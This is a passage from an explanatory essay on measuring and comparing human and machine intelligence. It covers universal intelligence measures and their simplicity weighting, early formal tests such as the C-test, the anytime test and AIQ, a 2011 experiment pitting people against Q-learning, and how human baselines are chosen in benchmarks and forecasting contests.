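No agent can succeed in every computable environment. For every environment that rewards an agent forever after one first action and never after another, there is one with the rewards swapped, and no agent can succeed in both. Even AIXI gets almost no reward when the reference machine favours the wrong environment. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation, which concerned simple reference machines, but they gave no proof of it.

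Their expectation is also least useful for comparing people with machines. It applies to agents that are strong almost everywhere, but a person and an AI system may have very different strengths and weaknesses. Their ranking depends more on the weights as these differences grow.

One also cannot assume that the differences average out over many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits account for almost all of an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex. A translator of a few dozen bits can rearrange the weights among these simple environments. The paper proposes comparing agents with ultrafilters, mathematical objects that determine, for any division of the environments into two groups, which group counts as the majority. This removes the heavy weight on simple environments, but there are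 infinitely many ultrafilters, and the resulting comparisons are even harder to compute than Υ.

Requiring symmetry is a more limited fix. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity produce symmetries in the intelligence scores. For example, if every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which high and low rewards are swapped, the crude trap that depends on the first action cancels out. A symmetric choice of weights can also give the random agent a score of exactly 1/2, a natural midpoint. But symmetry doesn't determine whether A or B should be simpler, so H and M can still swap places in the ranking.

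### Would a narrower set of tasks help?

Limiting the measure to tasks that people care about would exclude most of the artificial traps. Genewein and colleagues suggest a softer limit, which is to choose a reference machine on which the relevant environments are simple. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice "beyond a theoretical nuisance". As a possible remedy, they propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that the data shape the weights. The people who select the data would then influence the ranking. Language models, which have human culture built in, can also serve as reference machines.

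There is a good case for using knowledge of the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better on Earth. But if people care about both tasks A and B, narrowing the set of tasks does not change how H and M compare.

Careful selection of questions can at least make the correct answers depend less on the machine. Hernández-Orallo accepts a letter series only if every program of near-minimal length that fits it gives the same continuation. This excludes the series a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is to write the nth letter n times, the next letter is c, but if the rule is to write a once and every other letter twice, the next letter is d. The two rules are about equally long, so a small change to the machine could change which answer counts as correct. Excluding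 such questions doesn't determine how much weight a series question should get relative to a navigation task.

None of these replies establishes a general ranking of a person and a very different machine, but a narrower claim can be secure. If M scored 0.9 in A instead of 0.4, it would equal H there and beat H in B, so no weights could put H ahead on those two tasks. If M scored 0.8 in A, H could lead only if A had more than five times the weight of B, which would require A to be at least three whole bits simpler than B. A report could state this margin alongside the score so that readers could judge how much the ranking depends on the reference machine.

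### Why favour simple environments at all?

These disputes rest on the assumption that simpler environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, questions this. They consider "simplicity" too vague to settle anything, since people differ enormously in what they find simple and superintelligent machines might differ too. They also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find both simple and complex things, such as particles and the molecules and planets they form. They point out that the usual arguments for simplicity in machine learning are practical and do not assume that the truth is simple.

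*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that it is not evident why simplicity should matter for policy choices and other decisions. Part of this criticism is aimed at scientists who select one simple hypothesis and discard the rest. That part applies less to Υ, which keeps every computable environment and only gives the complex ones less weight, but the objection to the weights themselves remains.

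Legg and Hutter's defence is that an agent needs something besides its observations to choose between the explanations that fit them, and that it is rational to prefer the simplest. They illustrate this with a number series. Halving the weight for each extra bit is then natural, because each bit has two possible values.

A ranking also requires giving some environments more weight than others. If all eight possible sequences of three coin tosses count equally, every rule for guessing the third toss from the first two is right exactly half the time. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this idea, showing that under similar conditions no method is better than another on average. Critics have used them to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply, because Υ does not weight all environments equally.

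The weights must favor simplicity in a weak sense because their sum is finite. Only finitely many environments can have a weight above any given size, so beyond some level of complexity every weight must be below that size. This doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity, and it doesn't determine whether A or B is simpler.

The best support for these particular weights comes from prediction. As Young explains, the total error of a predictor that uses them, measured in bits, exceeds that of any computable rival by at most the length of the rival's program. This holds whether or not the world is simple, though the limit is looser for complex rivals. It is a good answer to Dominitz and Manski for prediction. But Υ measures how well agents act, and Leike and Hutter's trap shows that no comparable guarantee covers agents that have to act.

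Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, in which a decision maker starts by listing the possible states of the world. The decision maker then rules out any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. There are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions, but usually no single best choice. A cautious rule based on each agent's worst result ranks M above H, by 0.4 to 0.3, while equal weights give a tie at 0.6.

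This approach makes the judgement explicit, but it cannot produce a universal ranking either. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent has a rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so the first step rules out no agent. The step becomes useful only after someone has chosen which environments count, and any ranking it then gives applies only to those.

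## What happened when humans and machines took the same test?

In 2011, researchers in Spain and Australia gave 20 people and a simple learning algorithm the same test, which they had built from the theory behind universal intelligence. It was one of several attempts to turn formal definitions of intelligence into tests that an agent could take. On a scale where random play averages 0 and the maximum is 1, the algorithm scored 0.259 and the people 0.237. The researchers thought something was wrong with the test, because they had no doubt that people were more intelligent than the algorithm.

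### Letter series

The earliest of these tests is older than Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000. It consists of letter series that a computer generates and ranks by Levin's Kt, the computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

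| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second mixes two series, one that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). The difficulty of each item comes from the program that generates it, so the examiner knows the difficulty before anyone tries the item.

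Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is encouraging because the difficulties weren't set using human results, though some agreement was expected because IQ tests also contain letter series. A correlation among people also doesn't show that a machine's score would mean the same thing. Hernández-Orallo had planned to test machines as well, but then a simple program scored reasonably well on some IQ tests, which suggested that letter series covered only part of intelligence.

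The C-test also doesn't measure abilities that depend on acting, such as exploring and planning, because nothing the test-taker does changes the next letter. Hernández-Orallo had already suggested a partial remedy in 2000, in which the examiner would present the series one at a time and reveal the right answer after each guess, perhaps with rewards and penalties, so that even a test-taker without language could learn what to do.

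### A test that adapts to the test-taker

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an interactive test for any agent, whatever its intelligence or speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected that drawing environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights would select the same few simple environments repeatedly. By their rough estimate, about 16 environments with complexities of up to four bits would carry about 95 percent of the weight. But choosing more complex environments doesn't guarantee harder ones. For example, an environment could be trivial unless the agent starts with one particular sequence of ten presses on two buttons. Its program may be long, but an agent pressing at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the difficult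 part.

The test required every environment to have two properties. First, the agent's actions must always be able to affect its future reward, which rules out dead ends. In draughts, for example, a player can reach a position where every move loses, but its moves still affect its reward if losing in 45 moves scores better than losing in 25. Second, rewards must range from −1 to 1 and average 0 for an agent that acts at random. Zero then represents random performance, and an agent can't raise its score just by playing more rounds.

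The test runs as follows:

1. It starts with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. The agent plays a new environment of about the current complexity until the time runs out, and the examiner records its average reward, R.
3. The complexity is multiplied by 1 + R/2 and the time limit by 1.5.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the examiner stops the test. The score is the average reward over all the environments played.

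An average reward of 0.5 raises the complexity from 8 to 10. The time limit reaches about one second after 34 environments and just over two minutes after another 12. A person would be too slow to do anything in most of the first 34, but those environments take only about two seconds in total. The examiner doesn't need to know in advance whether the test-taker is a person or a fast program.

Some of the rules are meant to prevent cheating. If any negative reward, however small, led to an easier environment, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, deliberately earn −0.01 in the next, and return to the easy level, for an average of about 0.5. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the complexity from 2 to 3, and the agent has to earn −0.67 to bring it back to 2, for an average of only about 0.17.

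Another trick is to act at random, stop after a lucky reward and wait for the time to run out. To counter this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only some of an agent's actions if it stops early. If its last action comes a tenth of the way through the available time, they count only the first tenth of its actions.

A weakness of the design is that the score doesn't directly include difficulty. Two agents could have the same average reward even if one earned it in much harder environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest looking at the difficulty levels reached as extra information, but not as a separate measure of intelligence. They expect able agents to keep earning rewards in a very long test, because complex environments also contain simple patterns. They leave open whether this holds for the measure of complexity they used.

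### Algorithmic IQ

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stayed closer to Υ. Its test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates random programs and uses each one as an environment. Shorter programs are more likely to come up, so the test doesn't have to calculate weights. The score is the agent's average reward over the sample.

Sampling avoids having to find the shortest program for each environment, which is extremely slow. Legg and Veness note that establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs. But with sampling, they know only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's true complexity.

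Legg and Veness used a reference machine that runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. Each program takes the agent's actions as input, and the first two symbols of its output are the reward and the observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, never read the input, or never wrote an output. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score 0.

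They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 rounds per program, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. an agent that acts at random;
2. an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations;
3. a basic version of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm;
4. a version of Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a reward;
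5. a version that adjusts its own learning rate;
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI ranked lower while the other agents kept their order, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of observation and reward. These were small changes to a single reference machine, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would rank on a very different one. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct.

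No people took the test, which is too long for a person to complete. At four seconds per action, the 100,000 rounds for one program would take more than four and a half days without a break, and all 10,000 programs would take about 127 years. Even a short version might be difficult, since many environments generated by programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

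In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the anytime test to people and to Q-learning. The difficulty did not adapt to the test-taker, and speed did not count. The experiment was part of the anYnt project, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to the project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page.

Each environment is a set of cells with random connections between them. At every step, the test-taker stays put or moves to a connected cell. Two other agents, called Good and Evil, repeat the same fixed sequence of actions but start in different cells. Good leaves a positive reward in the cell it enters and Evil leaves a negative one, and the rewards disappear after one step. The test-taker therefore needs to work out which agent is Good and predict where it will go next.

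The seven environments had from three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps, and each larger one lasted ten steps more than the one before, up to 80, for a total of 350. Good and Evil repeated a sequence whose average length equaled the number of cells. The researchers estimated four seconds per step, so a person would need a little over 20 minutes.

The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They learned from the instructions which symbol represented them, that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible, and that speed didn't matter. They had to discover everything else, including the roles of Good and Evil. The screen showed the cells as coloured squares, with an upward arrow for a positive reward and a downward arrow for a negative one.

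Q-learning played the same 140 environments, seven for each person. It keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation, here each arrangement of the agents in the cells. After every step, it moved its estimate for the action it had just taken 5 percent of the way towards a new value. This value was the reward it had just received plus 35 percent of the best estimate for its new situation.

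| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.444 | −0.257 |
| Environment sizes at which this correlation was significant | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (F(1,19) = 0.461, P = 0.506). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time. This doesn't prove that humans and Q-learning were equally good, because the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09.

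Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil repeated and measuring the length of the result. Both people and Q-learning earned lower rewards when the sequence was more complex, as the theory predicts. But complexity accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7 percent of the variation in people's.

Q-learning was already a basic algorithm in 2011, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider it very intelligent. We can learn about an early test from the experiment, but not how today's AI systems compare with people.

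### Why didn't people do better?

Before the test, the researchers chose Q-learning's two settings, the 5 and 35 percent above, by trying 400 combinations in random environments, for a total of about four billion steps. It is unclear how much this tuning helped. People had no practice, but they could carry what they learned from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

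The small sample is a weaker explanation. More participants would have given a more precise result, but even the end of the confidence interval that favours people puts them only 0.05 ahead, far from the large gap the researchers expected. Insa Cabrera's (2011) master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, adds that university staff and students probably have above-average intellectual abilities. A sample of the general population might have scored lower.

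The thesis also reports answers to a questionnaire given after the test. Most people understood how the environments worked only about halfway through, and had acted mostly at random until then. The colours of the cells distracted them because they looked for a nonexistent link between colour and reward. Nearly all eventually noticed Good and Evil and realised that both followed a pattern, but they found the patterns hard to memorise.

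Other results suggest that people would have scored much higher if they had understood the test sooner. The researchers also tested a program that moves to Good's cell whenever Good is within reach and otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil. It averaged about 0.5 in similar environments with nine cells, twice what people or Q-learning scored. The program doesn't learn, but its rule already specifies which agent is Good. A person who knew this could have followed the same rule without memorising any patterns.

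However, people's average reward did not change significantly in the later environments, although it should have risen if late understanding were the whole explanation. The later environments also had more cells and longer patterns, so the added difficulty may have cancelled out the benefit of what people had learned. A practice round or a random order of sizes would have helped to separate the two effects.

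The environments also suited Q-learning. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noted that the environments had no noise and that Good and Evil never reacted to the test-taker. The possible situations were few enough for Q-learning to store in its table. Legg and Veness likewise suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

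People also had little chance to use what they already knew. The researchers avoided meaningful symbols, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, which would have given people an unfair hint. They did not list this among their explanations, but it removed an advantage people have in everyday life, where they usually know something about what the objects in a new problem mean. The 2012 paper also notes that the environments were independent of one another, so people could not build on earlier solutions.

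A longer or harder test might not have favoured people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that people already struggled with the most complex patterns and that Q-learning needs many steps to reach its best performance. More time might therefore have increased its lead. In one eight-cell environment described in the thesis, Q-learning reached an average of about 0.625 after 10,000 steps.

### Can one scale hold both?

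Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a test can work for people and for machines separately and still fail to place them on the same scale. In their results, both groups earned lower rewards as complexity increased, but the scores did not show the difference in intelligence that the researchers expected between people and machines.

This conclusion depends on what the researchers already believed. Insa Cabrera writes that they assumed, without testing it, that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. That is reasonable, since Q-learning with a table cannot hold a conversation or learn a trade. But if human judgement decides whether a formal test has given the right answer, the test provides no independent evidence for the ranking. The test can still be useful where people have no firm opinion, provided it gets the obvious cases right.

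The result fits Legg and Hutter's suggestion that people might not score much higher on Υ than some machine learning algorithms, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. The researchers fixed the number of cells in advance and limited Good and Evil to repeated sequences, so they did not sample from all computable environments. Legg and Veness thought the test departed significantly from Υ for this reason.

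Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, interpreted the failure differently. They concluded that the test did not measure intelligence properly, but saw no evidence that it was unsuitable for such different test-takers.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blamed how the environments were chosen. If simple environments are the most likely to be chosen, almost none will involve rich interaction, and even a complex environment may just contain a long pattern. They wanted more environments where a test-taker has to build on earlier knowledge, respond to others and cooperate.

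### The same task through different interfaces

A person and a program cannot take a test in exactly the same form. In the 2011 experiment, people saw coloured squares, while Q-learning received strings such as 101|000|010. Each block stands for a cell, and its three digits show whether Good, Evil and Q-learning are there, in that order. Here, Good and Q-learning are in the first cell, the second is empty and Evil is in the third. Q-learning had no information about what the digits meant, but its input also had no distracting colours.

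Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with many possible interfaces. A fair interface should neither add nor hide information about the task. One way to make this precise is to require a one-to-one correspondence between situations in the task and their representations in the interface.

They note that this isn't enough, because translating between the two may take a lot of work. An encrypted version of the screen would contain the same information for anyone with the key, but a person would spend the whole test decoding it. The colours in the 2011 experiment didn't hide any information either, but people lost time trying to make sense of them.

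An unsuitable interface can hide an ability completely. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have received the lowest possible score on a test that required speech or hand movements.

Even the layout of the cells can favour one kind of test-taker. The 2012 paper explains that the researchers avoided an ordinary two-dimensional grid because people and many animals have built-in abilities for finding their way in one. A program with built-in knowledge of distances would have a similar advantage. Connecting the cells at random removed both advantages, but it also put people in a kind of space they never encounter in everyday life.

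Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose giving the test in many configurations and using the test-taker's best result. This would reduce the risk of mistaking a poor interface for a lack of ability. Each score would then be a minimum, because someone might later find a better interface. In the 2011 experiment, for example, a version without colours might have raised the human average.

### Adding other minds

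In the 2011 test, Good and Evil move but don't respond to anyone. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, suggest that the lack of other minds may explain why the test did not separate people from simple algorithms. Simple programs are by far the most likely to be generated at random, so waiting for social behaviour to appear that way is hopeless, and testers need another way to choose the other agents.

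One proposal, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, is based on evolution. The first generation consists of random agents in random environments, with simple ones the most likely. Agents that earn little reward are more likely to die, and new ones take their place. Over many generations, the population should become more capable, so a newcomer would need more social intelligence to do well. The method is mainly theoretical because nobody knows how many generations it would take to produce interesting behaviour.

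Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simpler version with six agents in nine-cell environments. Three were learning algorithms, Q-learning and its close relatives SARSA and QV-learning. The other three were a random agent, the program that follows Good, and an "oracle" that can see where Good will move next. When each agent was alone with Good and Evil, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5, and the learners approached that average after 10,000 steps.

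When all six competed in the same environment, the learners did no better than the random agent, mainly because of the size of their tables. Each extra agent can be in any of nine cells, so five extra agents multiply the number of possible situations by up to 59,049. Without the oracle and the follower, the learners still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Q-learning and SARSA got close to 0.2 only when the random agent was also removed and the learners had 100,000 steps.

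When the agents cooperated by pooling their rewards, a learner could not easily attribute a reward to its own action or another agent's. In one version, two Q-learning agents teamed up against two SARSA agents. In each team, one agent averaged about 0.13 and the other stayed close to 0.

The researchers guessed that people would still manage in such environments and proposed repeating the 2011 comparison there. They may be right, since a person can ignore an agent that wanders at random, while these algorithms treat every change in its position as a new situation. But a human advantage here would mostly show a weakness of algorithms that store each situation separately, and the researchers acknowledged that methods that generalise across situations might do better. A random agent was enough to ruin the algorithms' scores, so the collapse does not show that the test measures social intelligence.

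Adding agents also removes the test's fixed zero point. The random agent scored slightly below 0 in competition because the others took most of the positive rewards, so the meaning of a score could depend on which other agents were present. If researchers choose new environments because Q-learning is known to fail in them, higher human scores could reflect that choice as much as any general difference in intelligence.

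## Which people should set the human baseline?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine, under stated conditions. Someone has to choose the people and the conditions before a machine can be called above or below the baseline. In the 2011 experiment, Q-learning had a small lead over 20 people from a university department. If those people had come from the general population, the lead might have been large, even though the algorithm would have played exactly the same way.

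### From the median adult to the organised team

The usual candidates for the human baseline are the median adult, the educated adult, the expert, the best individual and the organised team. These baselines can be far apart. Suppose an AI system scores 70 on a 100-point test, and the scores within each group of people roughly follow a bell curve.

| Group | Assumed scores | Position of the AI system | Question behind the comparison |
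|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | Mean 50, standard deviation 15 | Above 91% of them | Can it do what most people can do? |
| Adults who finished secondary school | Mean 55, standard deviation 14 | Above 86% of them | Can it match people with ordinary schooling? |
| Experts | Mean 80, standard deviation 8 | Above 11% of them | Could it do a professional's work? |
| Best of ten experts | About 92 | Below | Can it do what no tested person could? |
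| Organised team of experts | Depends on how well they work together | Probably below | Could it outdo an institution? |

The median adult is a sensible reference for abilities that nearly everyone develops, such as following a conversation or finding an object in a picture. For specialised tasks, it sets a very low bar. Most adults cannot read a brain scan, so a program could outperform them and still be useless to a hospital.

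If the best individual sets the baseline, the baseline depends on how many people take the test. In the example, the best of ten experts would score about 92 on average and the best of twenty about 95, although no expert has improved.

Researchers sometimes count a task as within human ability if at least one person solves it, which sets a much higher bar than the average person's performance. A note to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a study of the ARC visual puzzles in which online workers solved 64 percent of the public evaluation tasks on average. Each task went to ten workers, and 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. A system that solved 80 percent would therefore score above the average worker but below the ten workers combined. The combined score also doesn't show how hard each puzzle is, because even if each worker has only a one-in-four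 chance of solving it, at least one of ten will succeed 94 percent of the time.

A team may do better than any of its members, but it can also do worse, for instance if the others outvote the one person who knows the answer. To allow for this, Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size.

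### Google DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, proposes educated adults as the baseline. The team would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). It wants a broad sample to capture the full range of human abilities. It also wants to know how a system will do in real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and through formal education.

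These people would take the same tests as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format, access to external tools and any worked examples. The tests cover ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each ability, the researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the sample's median on all ten abilities as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but the half differs from one ability to the next. Few people are above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would be. In that second case, a system exactly at the median on all ten would also beat only one person in eleven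 on every ability. A system at the human median on every ability therefore has a more even set of abilities than most people have.

The highest level Burnell and colleagues discuss is the 99th percentile on every ability. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile also needs a large sample. With 100 people, it depends on the one or two highest scores, and with 1,000, about ten people score above it. Even then, the sample will miss rare abilities. If one adult in a million can do something, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do, and would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a score at this level.

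The paper is a proposal and reports no scores for real people. Its three example profiles use hypothetical systems and hypothetical human scores. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests inadequate, particularly for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They say they are working with academic researchers to build new ones.

The requirement of equal tools will be hard to apply. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users will never use the model on its own. They acknowledge that the same model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system has a built-in calculator, people presumably need one too.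 But a person also needs time to learn an unfamiliar tool, and the developers may have spent months training the system to use it.

Testing people and programs under identical conditions can also be unfair. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about interfaces applies here, since a table of numbers that suits a program may be slow for a person to use. A study could therefore follow the protocol exactly and still underestimate what people can do.

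### Conditions that researchers seldom report

Many tests of AI systems have no human baseline, and those that do often come with few details about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for vision-language models, AI models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the people and one stated the resolution of the screen they used. An AI model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the original report.

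The audit covered one collection of tests for one kind of model, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. When a test reports no time limit, people may have had as long as they liked, but readers can't tell. The difference matters because a person who looks at a crowded photograph for two seconds will miss things they would find in a minute.

The number of people tested also matters. Suppose 20 people average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for the wider group's average runs from about 43 to 57, so a system that scores 54 is not clearly above that average. With 1,000 people, the interval would shrink to about one point either side, and a score of 54 would be clearly above average. However, a larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong group, because testing 1,000 computer scientists would give a precise estimate only of how computer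 scientists do.

Effort and practice are harder to equalise. A person on a flat hourly rate earns nothing extra for a careful answer and may be tired by the fiftieth question, while pay doesn't affect a program's performance. The 2011 experiment was uneven in this way because it compared a tuned algorithm with unpractised people. A rested, practised and well-paid group better shows what people can do, while a tired and hurried group may be closer to how people do a dull task at work, so neither is the "true" human level.

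*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers must justify any difference in how they summarise the human and model scores, such as comparing the best person with the model's average. Those without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. Reporting these details lets readers see what kind of comparison was made, but it doesn't strengthen a weak baseline.

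### When people disagree with the answer key

A baseline also assumes that the test marks people's answers correctly. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) object in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a surprising number of tests for human-like abilities involve no human data. The test writers decide the right answers without checking whether other people agree.

Researchers took 30 items from each of nine widely used tests of social, moral and common-sense reasoning. They recruited 117 people online, paid them $15 an hour and collected 2,685 responses. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100 and then rated their own confidence. On average, their responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time.

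| Test | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony, dark humour, fantasy reasoning | 73% each |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 45% |

The last test has two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, which is higher than the human baseline of 45 percent. With an average of only about 300 responses per test, that difference could be due to chance, but people clearly did no better than guessing. For example, the official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

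Some of the disagreement may instead come from careless online participants, or from the difference between rating every answer on a scale and picking one. Ying and colleagues also chose these tests because they involve subjective judgement, and say their recommendations may not apply in the same way to fields such as theorem proving, where answers are right or wrong regardless of what people think. But for tests like these, the usual comparison can mislead badly. If people agree with the answer key 70 percent of the time and a model agrees with it 90 percent of the time, the model's 20-point lead may come from having learned the habits of whoever wrote the key.

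Ying and colleagues would use people's own responses as the standard, including how much those responses differ. If 60 percent of people find an act permissible and 40 percent don't, a human-like system should reproduce that split. They distinguish being human-like from human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do. A system that never makes the mistakes people make could be well above human level and not at all human-like.

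### Open contests, professionals and superforecasters

AI systems have recently competed with several groups of human forecasters, and the results depend heavily on the group. Both people and bots can enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. The margin over the best people may have been modest. On 20 August, the leading bot had 661 points, and the two people behind it had 621 and 588 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

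Metaculus also runs a separate series in which AI systems face ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals, as a team, beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference is tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, however, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

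Within a few months, AI systems won an open contest, roughly matched a team of professionals and finished behind the four best of those professionals. These results don't contradict one another, because the contests used different questions and had different human competitors.

Many entrants in an open contest hardly take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3 percent. But only 54 of those entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the lower half. The second ranking is the better comparison with people who made a serious attempt.

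First place in a large contest also depends partly on luck. Metaculus notes in its analysis of the spring round that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that someone is ranked wrongly by chance, so it treats the team comparison as more reliable than the individual ranking.

Metaculus formed both teams after the event by combining individual forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If most of ten forecasters give probabilities near 70 percent, one who says 20 percent hardly moves the median. Combining forecasts this way cancels out individual mistakes, but it isn't the same as having ten people divide up the research and argue about the answer.

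The choice of bots mattered just as much. The bot team was the ten best of 274 bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring, Metaculus had picked its ten bots using questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

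The method of combining results can also affect how large the gap between professionals and bots appears. In the spring round, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but their average lead was only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. This is consistent with a modest lead for either side, and Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie.

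A third group is the superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so none of them had answered the questions given to the AI systems in 2026. It compared the two groups using a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. By the definition used here, the extrapolation gives only an estimate of a human baseline, because the superforecasters and the AI systems did not do the same tasks.

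Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their predictions. Discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It also points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A system that copies such prices is largely repeating other forecasters' predictions.

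The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and its claim that Metaculus's professionals have won every round by a large margin doesn't match the two rounds of 2026. But its main objection is sound. The institute's result concerns individual superforecasters in 2024, so it doesn't show how AI systems would do against an organised team that revises its forecasts every week. The Metaculus results don't show this either, because neither of its teams was organised that way.

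### Generalists and specialists in diagnosis

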